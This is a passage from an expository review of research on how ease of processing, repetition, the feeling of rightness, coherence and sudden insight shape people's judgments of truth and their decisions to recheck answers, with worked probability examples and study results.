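- *Nondecision time* is the time spent on everything except weighing evidence, such as reading the words and pressing a key. If repetition shortens it, people take in the statement faster.
- *The starting point* is where the total begins. If repetition moves it closer to the upper limit, people lean towards "true" before they have weighed anything.
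- *The drift rate* is how quickly the evidence builds up in one direction. If repetition raises it, the statement itself produces more support for "true" with each moment of thought.

A nearer starting point and a higher drift rate both produce more "true" answers, so an experiment that recorded only the answers could not distinguish them. But they affect response times differently. A nearer starting point matters most for quick answers, whereas the effect of a higher drift rate builds up for as long as a person thinks.

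In the first experiment, 75 people judged repeated and new statements ten minutes and one week after the first exposure. Repetition had all three effects, each smaller after a week. In the second experiment, 81 people read questions, some of which they had seen before, and then judged one-word answers to them. This let Stump and colleagues time the reading separately from the decision. People read repeated questions faster and still leaned towards "true" from the start. But repetition no longer affected the drift rate when the model used only the time spent on the answer. The effect came back when the researchers added the reading time, perhaps because people begin to weigh a claim while reading it.

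The lean towards "true" is thus the more secure result, since the effect on drift depended on which seconds the researchers counted. Faster reading also appeared in both experiments, but it only lets a person start deciding sooner. The fluency account also assumes that easier reading causes the lean, and the model doesn't show whether it does.

### Learning what ease means

People can learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood, which is evidence that they use it as a cue. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth because, in their experience, easy statements have mostly been true. If so, experience with easy statements that are mostly false should teach them the opposite.

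Participants first judged statements that were obviously true or false, such as "A day has 24 hours" and "Aluminium is heavier than gold", and learned whether they were right. For some participants, every true statement was in a strong, easy-to-read colour and every false one in a faint colour. For others, the colours were reversed. Everyone then judged statements whose truth was harder to know, such as a claim about how cactuses reproduce, without feedback. Participants who had learned that easy-to-read statements were true called those statements true more often, as people usually do. Those who had learned that easy-to-read statements were false called the faint ones true more often.

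Unkelbach ran another experiment to check whether the second group had learned something about ease or only a rule about colours. This time the training used colour but the test used repetition. The reversal carried over, and participants judged repeated statements less true. This suggested that they had learned a new meaning for the feeling of ease, whatever had caused it.

That transfer was fragile. In the first of two later experiments with undergraduates, researchers tried to train 45 people to associate either strong colours or repetition with falsehood. The training reversed the effect of colour but not that of repetition. In the second experiment, they trained 53 people using colour, then varied colour and repetition together in the test. People trained to distrust strong colours did so, but they still found repeated statements truer. Repetition had an even larger effect on them than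 on people who had received the usual training, whereas a transfer would have made the effect smaller.

These samples were small, but the results make sense if people can distinguish two kinds of ease when both are present. A few dozen trials can teach someone that pale blue sentences are true in this experiment, but are less likely to override a lifetime of finding that familiar claims are usually correct. Reber and Unkelbach make a similar point about context using murder mysteries. Experienced readers of the genre know that the obvious suspect is never guilty, but they don't apply that rule elsewhere.

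Other evidence suggests that people interpret ease flexibly. In *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, Unkelbach and Stahl concluded that repetition automatically makes a statement easier to process, but that people don't interpret this ease automatically. The interpretation also depends on what people are trying to decide. In *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, repetition made information seem truer when people were asked about truth and more fake when they were asked about fakeness.

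Ease and pleasantness appear to be separate cues to truth. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) tested the simpler theory that ease feels pleasant and people confuse what is pleasant with what is true. They used pairs of claims such as "The divorce rate in Grenada is lower than in the rest of Spain" and the same sentence with "higher". Repetition made both the pleasant and the unpleasant versions seem truer. Claims that produced better feelings also seemed truer in general.

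### Is it a mistake to trust ease?

If people learned from experience to trust ease, the habit may be sensible. Brashier and Marsh give the usual argument for this. The question of Argentina's capital has one true answer and many false ones, so people hear "Buenos Aires" more often than "La Paz", "Lima" or "Montevideo". Speakers also mostly say what they believe. A claim that sounds familiar is therefore more likely to be right than a random alternative.

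Reber and Unkelbach put the argument in terms of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

They considered only statements that a person has met before, and assumed that an earlier encounter makes true and false statements equally likely to feel easy. Ease then doesn't change the probability that a statement is true, so P(true | easy) equals P(true), the share of those statements that are true. If the person has met more true statements than false ones, an easy statement is more likely true than not, and trusting it is more accurate than guessing.

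They illustrated this with 100 repeated statements, of which 90 are true. Suppose a person calls 60% of them true, close to the 58.7% that Unkelbach and Stahl found among 71 students. The person accepts 54 true statements and rejects 4 false ones, and so is right 58% of the time. If half the statements were true, the person would be right 50% of the time, and if none were, 40%.

This argument supports less than it seems to. Among statements a person has met before, ease can't help distinguish true from false, because every statement is equally easy. Someone who ignored ease and called all 100 statements true would be right 90 times. Ease helps only by separating familiar statements from unfamiliar ones, and how much it helps depends on what the unfamiliar ones are like. One of the paper's reviewers supposed that only one in a thousand of all possible statements is true, and that a third of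 the true ones but only one in a thousand of the false ones are easy. In that case, ease is very strong evidence, raising the probability of truth from 0.1% to about 25%, but an easy statement is still probably false.

No one knows how often the statements people encounter are true. Reber and Unkelbach cite studies that found few errors in encyclopedias, but encyclopedias are a narrow and unusually careful source. They also describe a case in which exposure is a poor guide. Stomach cancer killed about five times as many people as homicide, but homicide received far more news coverage, so people encountered many more examples of it.

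The argument that people learn to trust ease also requires true statements to feel easier than false ones. Five experiments with 712 participants in total tested this directly and found that people read true statements more easily than false ones. People also found correct calculations easier to read and listen to than incorrect ones, and another experiment found that the effect did not depend on how familiar the statements were. But in a large preregistered replication, the difference disappeared for statements whose truth the participants didn't know. People found statements easier to read when they believed them, whether or not they were correct.

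This makes ease a less useful cue than the argument suggests. People find a statement easy to read when they already know it is true, but then they don't need the cue. When people in the experiments were unsure about a statement, which is when a cue would help, true statements were no easier to read than false ones. People who hold a false belief will also find statements of it easy, and may take that ease as confirmation. However, these experiments measured ease of reading and listening, so they don't undermine the separate argument that people hear true claims more often.

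In *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, Orchinik, Rand and Bhui formally model how far a person should believe a statement, based on its initial plausibility, how many times a source has made it, and how likely the source is to tell the truth. In the model, believing a statement more when it is repeated makes beliefs more accurate if the source is credible but sometimes makes mistakes.

A simplified example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a source is three times as likely to make a given true claim as a given false one, and chooses each claim independently. Each time it makes the claim, the odds that the claim is true triple. Starting from 50%, the probability rises to 75% after one statement, 90% after two and 96% after three. The gains shrink, as they do in experiments on repetition. If the source never made mistakes, the first statement would make the claim certain and repetition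 would add nothing. If the source were three times as likely to make a given false claim as a given true one, the probability would fall to 25% after one statement and 10% after two, and people should believe the claim less each time.

The preprint of *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* tested that last prediction with 4,947 people online. In one condition, 12 of the 16 headlines that participants first saw were true, and in the other only 4 were. Participants saw six of the headlines repeatedly, and half of those six were true in both conditions. They later rated their belief in repeated and new headlines on a 100-point scale. Repetition had a much smaller effect on people who had seen mostly false headlines. A majority of them showed no effect, and some believed headlines less after repetition.

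On an earlier poster, Orchinik and colleagues reported a repetition effect of 2.0 points and a difference of 1.5 points between the conditions. Both are small on a 100-point scale, although headlines tend to show a weaker effect than trivia. A second study, with 2,484 people, used statements by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Repetition increased belief more when people trusted the politician who made the statement.

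People evidently adjust to the general quality of what they read, but the effect isn't rational in every case. In most laboratory experiments, the second showing of a statement carries no new information, because the experimenter chose at random which statements to repeat. Begg and colleagues' participants believed statements more after hearing them from someone they knew to be unreliable. Judging truth by ease can work well on average but still fail badly in particular cases, especially when a person has forgotten where a claim came from.

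### When ease is evidence

Ease is evidence of truth only if true claims are easy more often than false ones. Suppose that 100 of 200 claims are true, so a reader who knows nothing else should give each a 50% probability of being true. If 60 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones read easily, then 60 of the 100 easy claims are true, and ease raises the probability to 60%.

Now suppose that a skilled writer makes all 200 claims easy to read. Half of them are true, so an easy claim has a 50% chance of being true, as before. Then suppose that people promoting false claims work harder on their prose, so that 90 of the false claims are easy to read, but still only 60 of the true ones are. Of the 150 easy claims, 60 are true, so ease lowers the probability that a claim is true to 40%.

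| | Easy true claims, of 100 | Easy false claims, of 100 | Chance that an easy claim is true | Chance that a hard claim is true | Accuracy of accepting only easy claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims tend to be easier | 60 | 40 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Every claim is easy | 100 | 100 | 50% | no hard claims | 50% |
| False claims have more polish | 60 | 90 | 40% | 80% | 35% |

Someone who learned to trust ease in the first situation and kept doing so in the others would be overconfident about easy claims, by 10 percentage points in the second and 20 in the third. In the third, they would do better to treat hard-to-read claims as more likely to be true, as Unkelbach's participants learned to do. But his participants learned this from feedback after every statement, which a reader with no way to check claims doesn't get.

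People can discount a cue if they know what produced it. Reber and Unkelbach note that people usually assume a city they recognise is larger than one they don't, but not when the city is Chernobyl, because they know why they have heard of it. Readers could in principle also discount smooth prose when they know its author, whether a copywriter or an AI system, can make any claim read well.

The overall share of claims that are true matters too. If 90% of claims were true and the false ones were more polished, as in the last row of the table, an easy claim would still be true 86% of the time, compared with 97% for a hard one. A reader who trusted easy claims would usually be right and would have little reason to question the habit.

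## What is the feeling of rightness, and what does it control?

The feeling of rightness is how correct the first answer that comes to mind feels. According to Ackerman and Thompson, people who can't check their answer decide when to stop thinking partly based on this feeling.

This idea fills a gap in dual-process theories, which divide thinking into fast, effortless intuition and slow, effortful deliberation. Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) describe a common version, in which an intuitive answer always comes to mind and stands unless deliberation replaces it. The theory still has to explain why people deliberate about some answers and not others.

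### The two-response experiments

Researchers study the feeling of rightness with the two-response paradigm. For each problem, a participant goes through four steps:

1. They read the problem and give the first answer that comes to mind, as fast as they can.
2. They rate how right that answer feels, for example from 0 to 100.
3. They see the problem again and think about it for as long as they like.
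4. They give a final answer, which may be the same as the first.

The researchers then compare the rating with the time spent rethinking and with whether the answer changed. To make sure first answers are intuitive, they often set a deadline or give participants something to memorise at the same time. They also ask participants whether they gave the first answer that came to mind. Answering twice doesn't seem to distort the final answers, which are about as accurate as those of people who answer only once.

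Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook used this procedure in *Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition* (2011), with a different kind of problem in each of four experiments. Sixty people answered conditional reasoning questions, such as "If a car runs out of fuel, it stops. This car has stopped. Is it out of fuel?" Another 48 did a version with three terms, 128 did problems about probability, and 64 did syllogisms. In all four experiments, the weaker the feeling of rightness about a first answer, the longer people spent rethinking it and the more likely they were to change it.

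The probability problems set a statistic against a stereotype. Suppose a hall contains 995 accountants and 5 professional surfers, and someone picked at random has a deep tan and sun-bleached hair. "Surfer" comes to mind at once. But even if surfers were 50 times as likely as accountants to look like that, the person would still be about four times as likely to be an accountant (995 to 250). *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness* (Wang and Thompson, 2019) reports that people answered such problems more slowly than problems in which the statistic and the description agreed. Their first answers also felt less right to them, and they spent longer rethinking those answers and changed them more often.

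The feeling of rightness was a poor guide to accuracy. Wang and Thompson cite several studies in which confidence and accuracy were only weakly correlated. In their own experiments, people judged whether the conclusions of 32 syllogisms followed from the premises. Their ratings of how right their answers felt averaged 83 out of 100 in one experiment and 84 in another, even though accuracy in some conditions was no better than guessing.

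### Where the feeling comes from

The leading explanation for the feeling of rightness is answer fluency, or how easily an answer comes to mind. Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues (2013) found in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues* that faster first answers felt more right, and that this feeling predicted how long people spent rethinking an answer and whether they changed it.

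Mental shortcuts can produce this ease without improving the answer. In one well-known task, people see four cards and must decide which to turn over to test a rule such as "If a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other." Many people choose the A and the 3 because the rule mentions them, but turning over the 3 is useless, since nothing on its other side could break the rule. Wang and Thompson describe a version of this task in which people decided faster about the cards that the rule mentioned. Those decisions felt more right, and people reconsidered them less.

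Making the problem itself easier to read does not have the same effect. Alter and colleagues reported in 2007 that people reasoned more accurately when the print was hard to read, supposedly because the difficulty made them uneasy and so more careful. Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues only partly reproduced this. In five experiments, print quality had no effect on the feeling of rightness, later confidence or accuracy. People spent longer thinking about the hard-to-read problems but didn't change their answers more often. In two further experiments, hard-to-read print improved accuracy on Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test, but only among people of high cognitive ability.

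Alter and colleagues objected that the problems had been too hard for the participants. Thompson, Ackerman and colleagues (2013), in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency in the monitoring*, replied that participants got 61% and 71% of the syllogisms right in the comparable experiments, well above chance. They added that first answers came just as quickly in poor print as in clear print, so poor print had not made answers harder to produce. They suspect that it made people uneasy enough to think longer, but that most of them used the time to justify the answer they already had.

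These null results fit the weak effects of colour contrast on judgments of truth. How right an answer feels seems to depend much more on how it came to mind than on how the question looked.

### Does the feeling itself decide what people do?

People rethink fast answers less and feel surer of them, but that doesn't prove that the feeling makes them rethink less. Wang and Thompson tried to change the feeling without changing the speed of the answer. After each syllogism, they asked participants whether their chance of solving it correctly next time was higher or lower than a percentage chosen at random from 10, 20, 80 and 90. Participants then rated how right their answer felt and said whether they would like to try the problem again.

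The random number influenced the ratings by 2.2 points in the first experiment and 2.6 in the second, but people were no less likely to want another try after a high number. Two more experiments without the rating also showed no effect on that choice.

How quickly people answered a problem predicted whether they wanted to retry it. In each of the first two experiments, they wanted to retry 24% of the problems they had answered slowly, compared with 21% of those they had answered quickly in the first experiment and 16% in the second. Wang and Thompson conclude that ease influences both the feeling of rightness and the decision to rethink, and that changing the rating alone doesn't affect that decision.

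This conclusion is plausible but not secure. Wang and Thompson also made some syllogisms harder on purpose. People answered these more slowly and felt less sure of their answers, but they wanted to retry them more often in only the first of the four experiments. The researchers themselves suggest that a random number may have changed the figure people wrote down without changing the feeling. People said only whether they wanted to try again and never actually did, and they may have wanted to get a tedious task over with. In an earlier experiment by Yang and colleagues on memorising word pairs, random numbers did affect which pairs people chose to study again.

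The safest reading is that the feeling of rightness predicts whether people will think again, and that the ease of producing an answer affects both the feeling and whether they think again. Researchers have not yet separated the feeling from the ease well enough to say that the feeling itself determines whether people think again.

### Errors that people partly notice

The feeling of rightness depends on more than ease, because people often have some inkling of their most fluent mistakes. In *The influence of conflict monitoring on meta-reasoning and response times*, people were slower and less confident when a statistic and a stereotype pointed to different answers, whichever answer they gave. Ackerman and Thompson describe experiments in which people felt more strongly that they had made an error after wrong answers than after right ones. One used the bat-and-ball problem and others like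 it, and another asked whether the middle of three numbers, such as 12, 21 and 30, was the average of the outer two.

Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, tested whether people notice errors even when they have almost no time to think. They gave 100 Americans 20 trivia questions, half of which contained a false detail. One asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. The correct choice was "This question can't be answered in this form." Participants had five seconds to give their first answer while remembering a pattern of four crosses on a grid. They then rated their confidence from 0% to 100% and answered again with no time limit.

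First answers were correct for 89% of the ordinary questions but only 20% of the trick ones. People's confidence averaged 72% in their wrong first answers to the trick questions, compared with 90% in their correct first answers to the ordinary ones. The result held when the researchers removed the "don't know" responses, so the gap doesn't seem to come only from people who didn't know the subject. In 2017, Bago and De Neys had reported a similar drop in confidence for reasoning problems answered under time pressure. Beucler and colleagues also cite Mata and others, who dispute whether people detect such errors.

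People can thus tell their right answers from their wrong ones to some extent, even before they deliberate. But their calibration is very poor, since none of the answers they were 72% confident in was correct. When a trick question fooled more people, those who were fooled felt surer of their answers, and the few who spotted the trick felt less sure.

### Does slow thinking correct fast errors?

In the usual picture of fast and slow thinking, people who get a difficult problem right first think of the wrong answer and then correct it. The two-response paradigm can test this because it records both their first and final answers. In the first experiment by Beucler and colleagues, participants answered the trick questions as follows.

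| First answer | Final answer | Share of trick questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 62.9% |
| Right | Right | 19.2% |
| Wrong | Right | 16.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 1.2% |

Among participants who got at least one trick question right in the end, an average of 46% of their right answers had been right from the start. If correct answers always required deliberation, that figure would be zero. This matches earlier findings on reasoning problems by Bago and De Neys, among others. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) criticises the assumption that intuition produces one kind of answer and deliberation another.

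Deliberation still matters. Beucler and colleagues ran a second experiment with a four-second deadline and a harder pattern to remember. This time only 13% of first answers to the trick questions were right, but 34% of final answers were, nearly the same as in the first experiment. At most about two-fifths of the correct final answers could have been right from the start. Some of the "intuitive" successes in the first experiment may therefore have involved brief deliberation, although the two experiments used different people and the researchers had to discard nearly a third of the trials in the second.

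The table also shows that participants corrected only about a fifth of their wrong first answers (16.7 out of 79.6), even though they had unlimited time to reconsider and the instructions had warned them that some questions were impossible to answer. As in the 2011 experiments, they were more likely to change answers they had been less confident in.

### Lower standards as time passes

The feeling of rightness is about the first answer. For problems that take minutes, people must also decide when a later answer is good enough. They are usually less confident in the answers that took them longer. This is evidence against the simplest theory, that people set a target, such as 80% confidence, and work until they reach it. If they did, their confidence in their final answers would be about 80% however long they took.

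Ackerman (2013), in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, used the diminishing criterion model to explain when people stop working on a problem. In this model, confidence tends to rise as a person works, but the level of confidence they demand falls. They stop when the two meet, or when they reach the longest time they are willing to spend.

Suppose, for example, that a person requires 90% confidence before answering a problem and lowers that requirement by one percentage point per second. On an easy problem, they think of an answer after five seconds with 95% confidence and give it at once. On a hard one, they start at 30% confidence and gain half a point per second. After *t* seconds, their confidence is 30 + 0.5*t* and the requirement is 90 − *t*. These are equal when *t* = 40, so they answer after 40 seconds with 50% confidence. If the requirement had stayed at 90%, they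 would have worked for two minutes.

Ackerman tested the model on 44 students, who had to find a word that goes with each of three others, such as "apple" for "pine", "crab" and "sauce". The students rated their confidence after three seconds and then every 15 seconds until they answered. Their confidence rose as they worked, but they still ended up least confident in the answers that took longest.

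Half of the students could also answer "don't know", and 19 of these 22 did so at least once. Even so, their confidence in the slowest quarter of their answers averaged only 33%. Their initial confidence on the problems in the second-fastest quarter also averaged 33%, but they kept working on those. This comparison is suggestive, but a rating of 33% after three seconds may mean that someone has an early idea and expects to improve it, while the same rating after a minute describes a finished answer.

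Another explanation for the low confidence in slow answers is that people may take their own slowness as a sign that the problem is hard, which is answer fluency again. Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, argues that if this were the only explanation, time and confidence would be very closely related. But the correlation is moderate, at −0.42 in one study. Both explanations can be true, since people can read slowness as difficulty and also settle for an answer they are less sure of. Ackerman, Torgovitsky and Yom-Tov, in *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving*, applied the model outside the laboratory, to people searching the web.

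Ackerman's 2026 paper adds the rule that people give up when their confidence falls below a certain level, however long they have been working. In one experiment, 42 students answered multiple-choice analogies, rated their confidence, and then either submitted or withdrew each answer. They gained two points for submitting a correct answer, lost two for submitting a wrong one, and got nothing for withdrawing, so submitting raised their expected score only when an answer was more than 50% likely to be right. They withdrew 13% of their answers. Their confidence in these averaged 30%, and 30% were correct, compared with 74% of the answers they submitted.

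Confidence worked well there because the analogies were not designed to mislead. Ackerman contrasts two kinds of problem from an earlier study in which people could answer "I don't know". People said "I don't know" on about 25% of the three-word problems, and 55% of the answers they submitted were correct. On misleading problems like the bat and the ball, they said "I don't know" only 7% of the time, although only about 35% of their submitted answers were correct.

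### When a strong feeling ends the check

These results matter for anyone who checks work, because the share of errors a person finds is the share they decide to check multiplied by the share of those checks that succeed.

Suppose someone has made 100 errors and feels doubtful about 30 of them. They check only those 30, with a method that catches 80% of errors, and so find 24. A perfect method would raise this to 30. Checking all 100 with the original method would find 80. If most errors feel right, improving the method helps far less than checking answers that feel right. But 80 may be too high, because the errors that feel right could also be harder to spot. The participants who saw the Moses question a second time could have checked it then, but most still missed the problem.

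Outside the laboratory, no one asks the question a second time. A person who feels sure moves on, so strong feelings of rightness may leave more errors uncorrected in ordinary work than in these experiments. Falling standards are a separate risk, because someone who has struggled with a problem for an hour may accept an answer they would have rejected in the first five minutes.

Almost all of this evidence comes from people judging their own answers. They typed in solutions to the three-word and bat-and-ball problems, and chose answers from a list for the trick questions and analogies. The syllogism task came closest to reviewing someone else's work, because the experimenters supplied the conclusion. But participants rated how right their own verdict felt, and the conclusion was a single sentence with no supporting argument.

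Someone reading a colleague's finished solution doesn't produce the answer, so it can't feel right because it was easy to produce. It might instead feel right because a verdict such as "this looks fine" came easily. Ackerman and Thompson describe experiments in which people judged ready-made solutions and were more likely to accept those that appeared slightly sooner. The experiments measured whether people accepted a solution, but not whether a strong feeling of rightness made them stop checking it. It is reasonable to expect a reviewer who feels sure after one reading to stop early too, but this is an inference from how people treat their own answers.

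## Why do coherence and sudden insight feel like proof?

Someone else's argument can feel right because its parts seem to fit together. People can sense such a fit before they can say what it is, and psychologists study this ability with sets of three words. MILK, CLOUD and RABBIT all go with "white", whereas DREAM, BALL and BOOK have no obvious word in common. People who see a set briefly usually can't name the linking word, but they can tell better than chance whether one exists.

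Topolinski (2009), in *A fluency-affect intuition model*, a doctoral thesis based on experiments with Fritz Strack, explains this ability as a chain of four steps:

1. Reading the three words weakly activates the linking word in memory.
2. The linking word makes the third word of the triad easier to process.
3. This unexpected ease produces a slight good feeling.
4. When a researcher asks whether the words are linked, the person relies on that feeling.

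There is some evidence for each step. People recognised "white" as a real word faster after reading a triad of words linked to it than after reading three unrelated words, although nobody had told them about the links. They were also 57 milliseconds quicker to confirm that a triad contained only real words when the words were linked. While people read linked triads, sensors on their faces picked up more activity in the smiling muscle and less in the frowning muscle than when they read unlinked ones.

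To test the last step, Topolinski and Strack played music while people judged triads. They told some participants that the music affected their emotional reactions to the words, which gave them a reason to discount any good feeling. These participants could no longer tell linked triads from unlinked ones. They told others that the music affected how easily they could read the words, and this group did as well as usual. So people seem to rely on the good feeling without noticing the ease that causes it.

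This kind of feeling can also come from something irrelevant. In one experiment, 30 people judged triads shown in strong or faint colours. The researchers left out triads that participants had solved, so only intuitive judgments counted.

| | Strong colours | Faint colours |
|---|---|---|
| Linked triads that people judged to be linked | 36% | 25% |
| Unlinked triads that people judged to be linked | 20% | 10% |

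Strong colours made triads (sets of three words) seem more coherent, whether or not the words were linked. *d*′, a measure of how well people told linked triads from unlinked ones, is about 0.5 for strong colours and 0.6 for faint ones when calculated from the averages. The colours therefore mainly changed response bias, or how readily people called a triad coherent. In another experiment, people judged unlinked triads of pleasant words in strong colours to be linked more often than linked triads of unpleasant words in faint colours, such as SALT, DROWN and RAIN, which all go with "water".

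These experiments were small, several with about 30 people, and the effect of colour on judgments of truth has not held up well. The chain may also apply only to coherence, since ease and pleasantness appeared to be separate cues when people judged truth.

Sweklej and Balas (2024), in *Semantic versus perceptual priming*, compared two ways of making words easier to process. Participants saw four words, three of them linked, and had to pick the odd one out. In the first study, of 108 people, the researchers sometimes flashed the word that linked the three for 80 milliseconds beforehand. This raised accuracy from 46% to 61%, and confidence from 3.8 to 5.6 out of 10.

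In the second study, with 104 people, they flashed the three linked words themselves, which made the words easier to see but gave no further clue to the link. Accuracy hardly changed (33%, against 32% after random words), but confidence rose by about a quarter of a point. That rise is less certain because it was not significant in an analysis that took accuracy into account. Still, the two studies suggest that ease is most useful when it comes from the relation people are judging.

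### From coherent to correct

Judging that an answer is correct is very different from sensing that three words belong together. Topolinski and Reber came closer to studying such judgments in 2010, when they showed people problems, such as anagrams, each followed by a proposed solution. People judged a solution correct more often if it appeared 50 milliseconds after the problem than if it appeared after 150 or 300 milliseconds, whether or not it was correct. The researchers had chosen the delay, so it didn't indicate whether the solution was correct. But people may find it easier to connect a solution with the problem when it appears almost at once.

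Symmetry has a similar effect. Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer (2008) showed people additions made of dots, too briefly for careful counting. People were more likely to accept a sum as correct when the dots formed symmetrical patterns, even though the pattern had nothing to do with the total. Mathematicians sometimes treat the beauty of a result as a sign that it is true, and in their work it may well be one.

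In both experiments, someone else supplied the answer, but it was only a single word or number. Readers have far more to check in a long argument.

### Agreement among one's own thoughts

People also become more confident when their own thoughts agree with one another. *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) describes how someone choosing between two answers calls to mind a sample of considerations, such as memories, associations and hunches. They choose the answer most of these favour, and the more the considerations agree, the more confident they feel. Koriat compares this to a statistician testing a hypothesis on a sample. Confidence reflects how likely a new sample would be to produce the same choice.

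The important assumption is that people draw their considerations from a largely shared pool. Suppose people are asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, and 70% of the considerations in the pool favour Sydney, perhaps because it is bigger and more famous. Each person draws five considerations at random and chooses the city that most of them favour. About 84% of people will then choose Sydney, which is wrong. On average, 77% of their considerations will agree with their choice. Among the 16% who choose Canberra, the average is only 64%, so the people who are right will be less confident.

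Thinking of more considerations makes this worse. If people thought of 15 instead of five, about 95% would choose Sydney. The extra considerations come from the same misleading pool, so they add agreement but no independent evidence.

The model therefore predicts that confidence follows the popularity of an answer rather than its accuracy. Koriat had already found this pattern with general-knowledge questions in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008). People who answered correctly were more confident than people who didn't when most people knew the right answer, but less confident when most people got the question wrong. Koriat and Adiv review similar results from other kinds of judgment in *The Self-Consistency Theory of Subjective Confidence* (2015). The trick questions about Moses fit too, since the people who were fooled were surer of their answers on the questions that fooled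 more people.

These results don't prove that people count up considerations, because researchers can't observe which considerations a person samples. Popular answers may also come to mind faster, in which case answer fluency would produce much the same pattern. The two explanations are hard to separate because a person whose considerations all favor one answer will usually answer quickly.

Relying on agreement is sensible if the popular answer is usually right, as it is for most general-knowledge questions. Koriat (2018) argues that this habit suits the environments people normally live in, even though it misleads them on questions that most people get wrong. Koriat (2024) suggests that confidence tracks the reliability of a choice and only indirectly its accuracy. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy is reliable but inaccurate, and weighing yourself again will not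 reveal the error.

### Sudden insight

Insight is a more dramatic form of the same experience. A person who has been stuck suddenly sees the answer and feels certain of it, but generally can't say how they got there. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) describe a classic experiment by Maier in which people had to tie two hanging strings together. They often found the solution shortly after Maier gave them a hint, but said they hadn't noticed the hint. If people can't see the reasoning behind an idea, the feeling that comes with it may be the best evidence they have of its quality.

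People can judge a claim truer because an unrelated "Aha!" experience happened at the same moment, an error called insight misattribution. In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) tested this with 300 people, who unscrambled a word in a statement and then rated how true the statement was. Indiana Public Media (2023) gives the example "ithlium is the lightest of all metals", a statement Hasher and colleagues had used, unscrambled, in 1977. People rated statements as truer if they had solved the anagram, even when the statement was false. The effect was largest when they also reported an Aha (*d* = 0.63).

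In a larger study, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) asked two samples of 1,500 Americans to rate claims that nobody can settle by looking them up. Some participants saw 15 claims that each ended in an anagram, such as "Free will is a powerful oinliusl". They had 15 seconds to solve each anagram before the full claim appeared ("Free will is a powerful illusion"). They rated the claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true), and then said whether they had experienced an Aha moment. The other participants rated the complete claims without solving anagrams.

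In a second experiment, the researchers analysed data from 676 of the 1,564 participants. Some worked on the anagram as part of the claim, as before. Others worked on it separately, waited ten seconds, and then saw the claim. The average ratings were as follows.

| | All anagrams, with an Aha | All anagrams, no Aha | Solved anagrams, with an Aha | Solved anagrams, no Aha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 7.21 | 6.35 | 7.28 | 6.29 |
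| Second sample | 7.34 | 6.52 | 7.29 | 6.45 |
| Second experiment, anagram within the claim | 7.54 | 6.60 | 7.45 | 6.73 |
| Second experiment, claim ten seconds later | 6.20 | 6.02 | 6.17 | 5.93 |

When the anagram was part of the claim, participants rated the claim almost a point higher if they had an Aha. The effect was small (*d* of about 0.23 to 0.25) because ratings of the claims varied so much. After the ten-second delay, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The delay seems to matter, but the evidence is mixed, because among correctly solved anagrams the effect of an Aha did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

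Participants who did the anagrams also gave higher ratings overall than those who only read the claims, by 0.87 points in the first sample and 0.59 in the second. This comparison is weaker evidence for insight misattribution, partly because the anagram groups lost many more people to exclusions and dropout. In the first sample, 443 participants remained in the anagram group, compared with 807 in the group that only read the claims. The anagram groups also saw each claim twice, first with a scrambled word and then complete, so some of the gap may be due to repetition. The second experiment has the same problem, because people in the delay condition saw the claim only once.

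Repetition can't explain why an Aha made a difference within the same group. But Laukkonen and colleagues didn't control who had an Aha, and they asked about it only after the truth rating, so someone who agreed with a claim might have been readier to report one. They found that the most and least believable claims produced Ahas about equally often. This makes it unlikely that believability caused the Ahas in general, but it could still have influenced individual answers.

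### How far to trust an insight

Insights usually accompany correct solutions. In the first sample of the 2022 study, the reported averages imply that people solved about 64% of the anagrams that gave them an Aha and 22% of the others. An Aha was therefore good evidence about the anagram, but people mistakenly treated it as evidence about free will.

The same averages imply that more than a third of the Ahas occurred with anagrams that people had failed to solve. Perhaps some people had an Aha when the full claim revealed the answer. If so, a well-timed explanation could be enough to give readers an insight without their having to work anything out.

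Laukkonen and colleagues argue that ease alone doesn't explain their results, because an Aha raised ratings even among solved anagrams. But some solved anagrams are much easier than others, and those may be the ones that produce an Aha. *Aha! moments correspond to metacognitive prediction errors* (2026) proposes that people predict how long a problem will take them and have an Aha when they solve it much faster than expected. On this account, the Aha feels good, much as an unexpected reward does, because it suggests that they are more capable than they had thought. Two large preregistered experiments found the predicted link between these prediction errors and Aha moments.

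On this theory, the feeling of insight depends on the solver's expectations as well as the solution. A crossword clue that takes ten seconds might thrill someone who expected to need five minutes and leave an expert unmoved, although both reach the same answer. Insights can still be reliable on this theory. A solution that suddenly accounts for every letter of an anagram is usually right, and the solver can check it at a glance. People can rarely check explanations of politics or history this way, so insights outside puzzles may deserve less trust than the success of insights on puzzles suggests.

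Researchers can also produce false insights on purpose. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer and colleagues showed people words related to a target word, then gave them an anagram that resembled the target but had a different solution. Many participants "solved" it with the target word and had an Aha experience. The effect required both the related words and the visual resemblance. False insights felt weaker than true ones, so the feeling carried some information about accuracy.

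### Nguyen's argument about clarity

If insight makes claims more believable, people might use it to persuade. Warren, writing for the British Psychological Society, wonders whether advertisers already do this by putting small riddles on posters in buses and Tube trains. In *The Seductions of Clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) raises a broader worry, mainly that people will stop asking questions.

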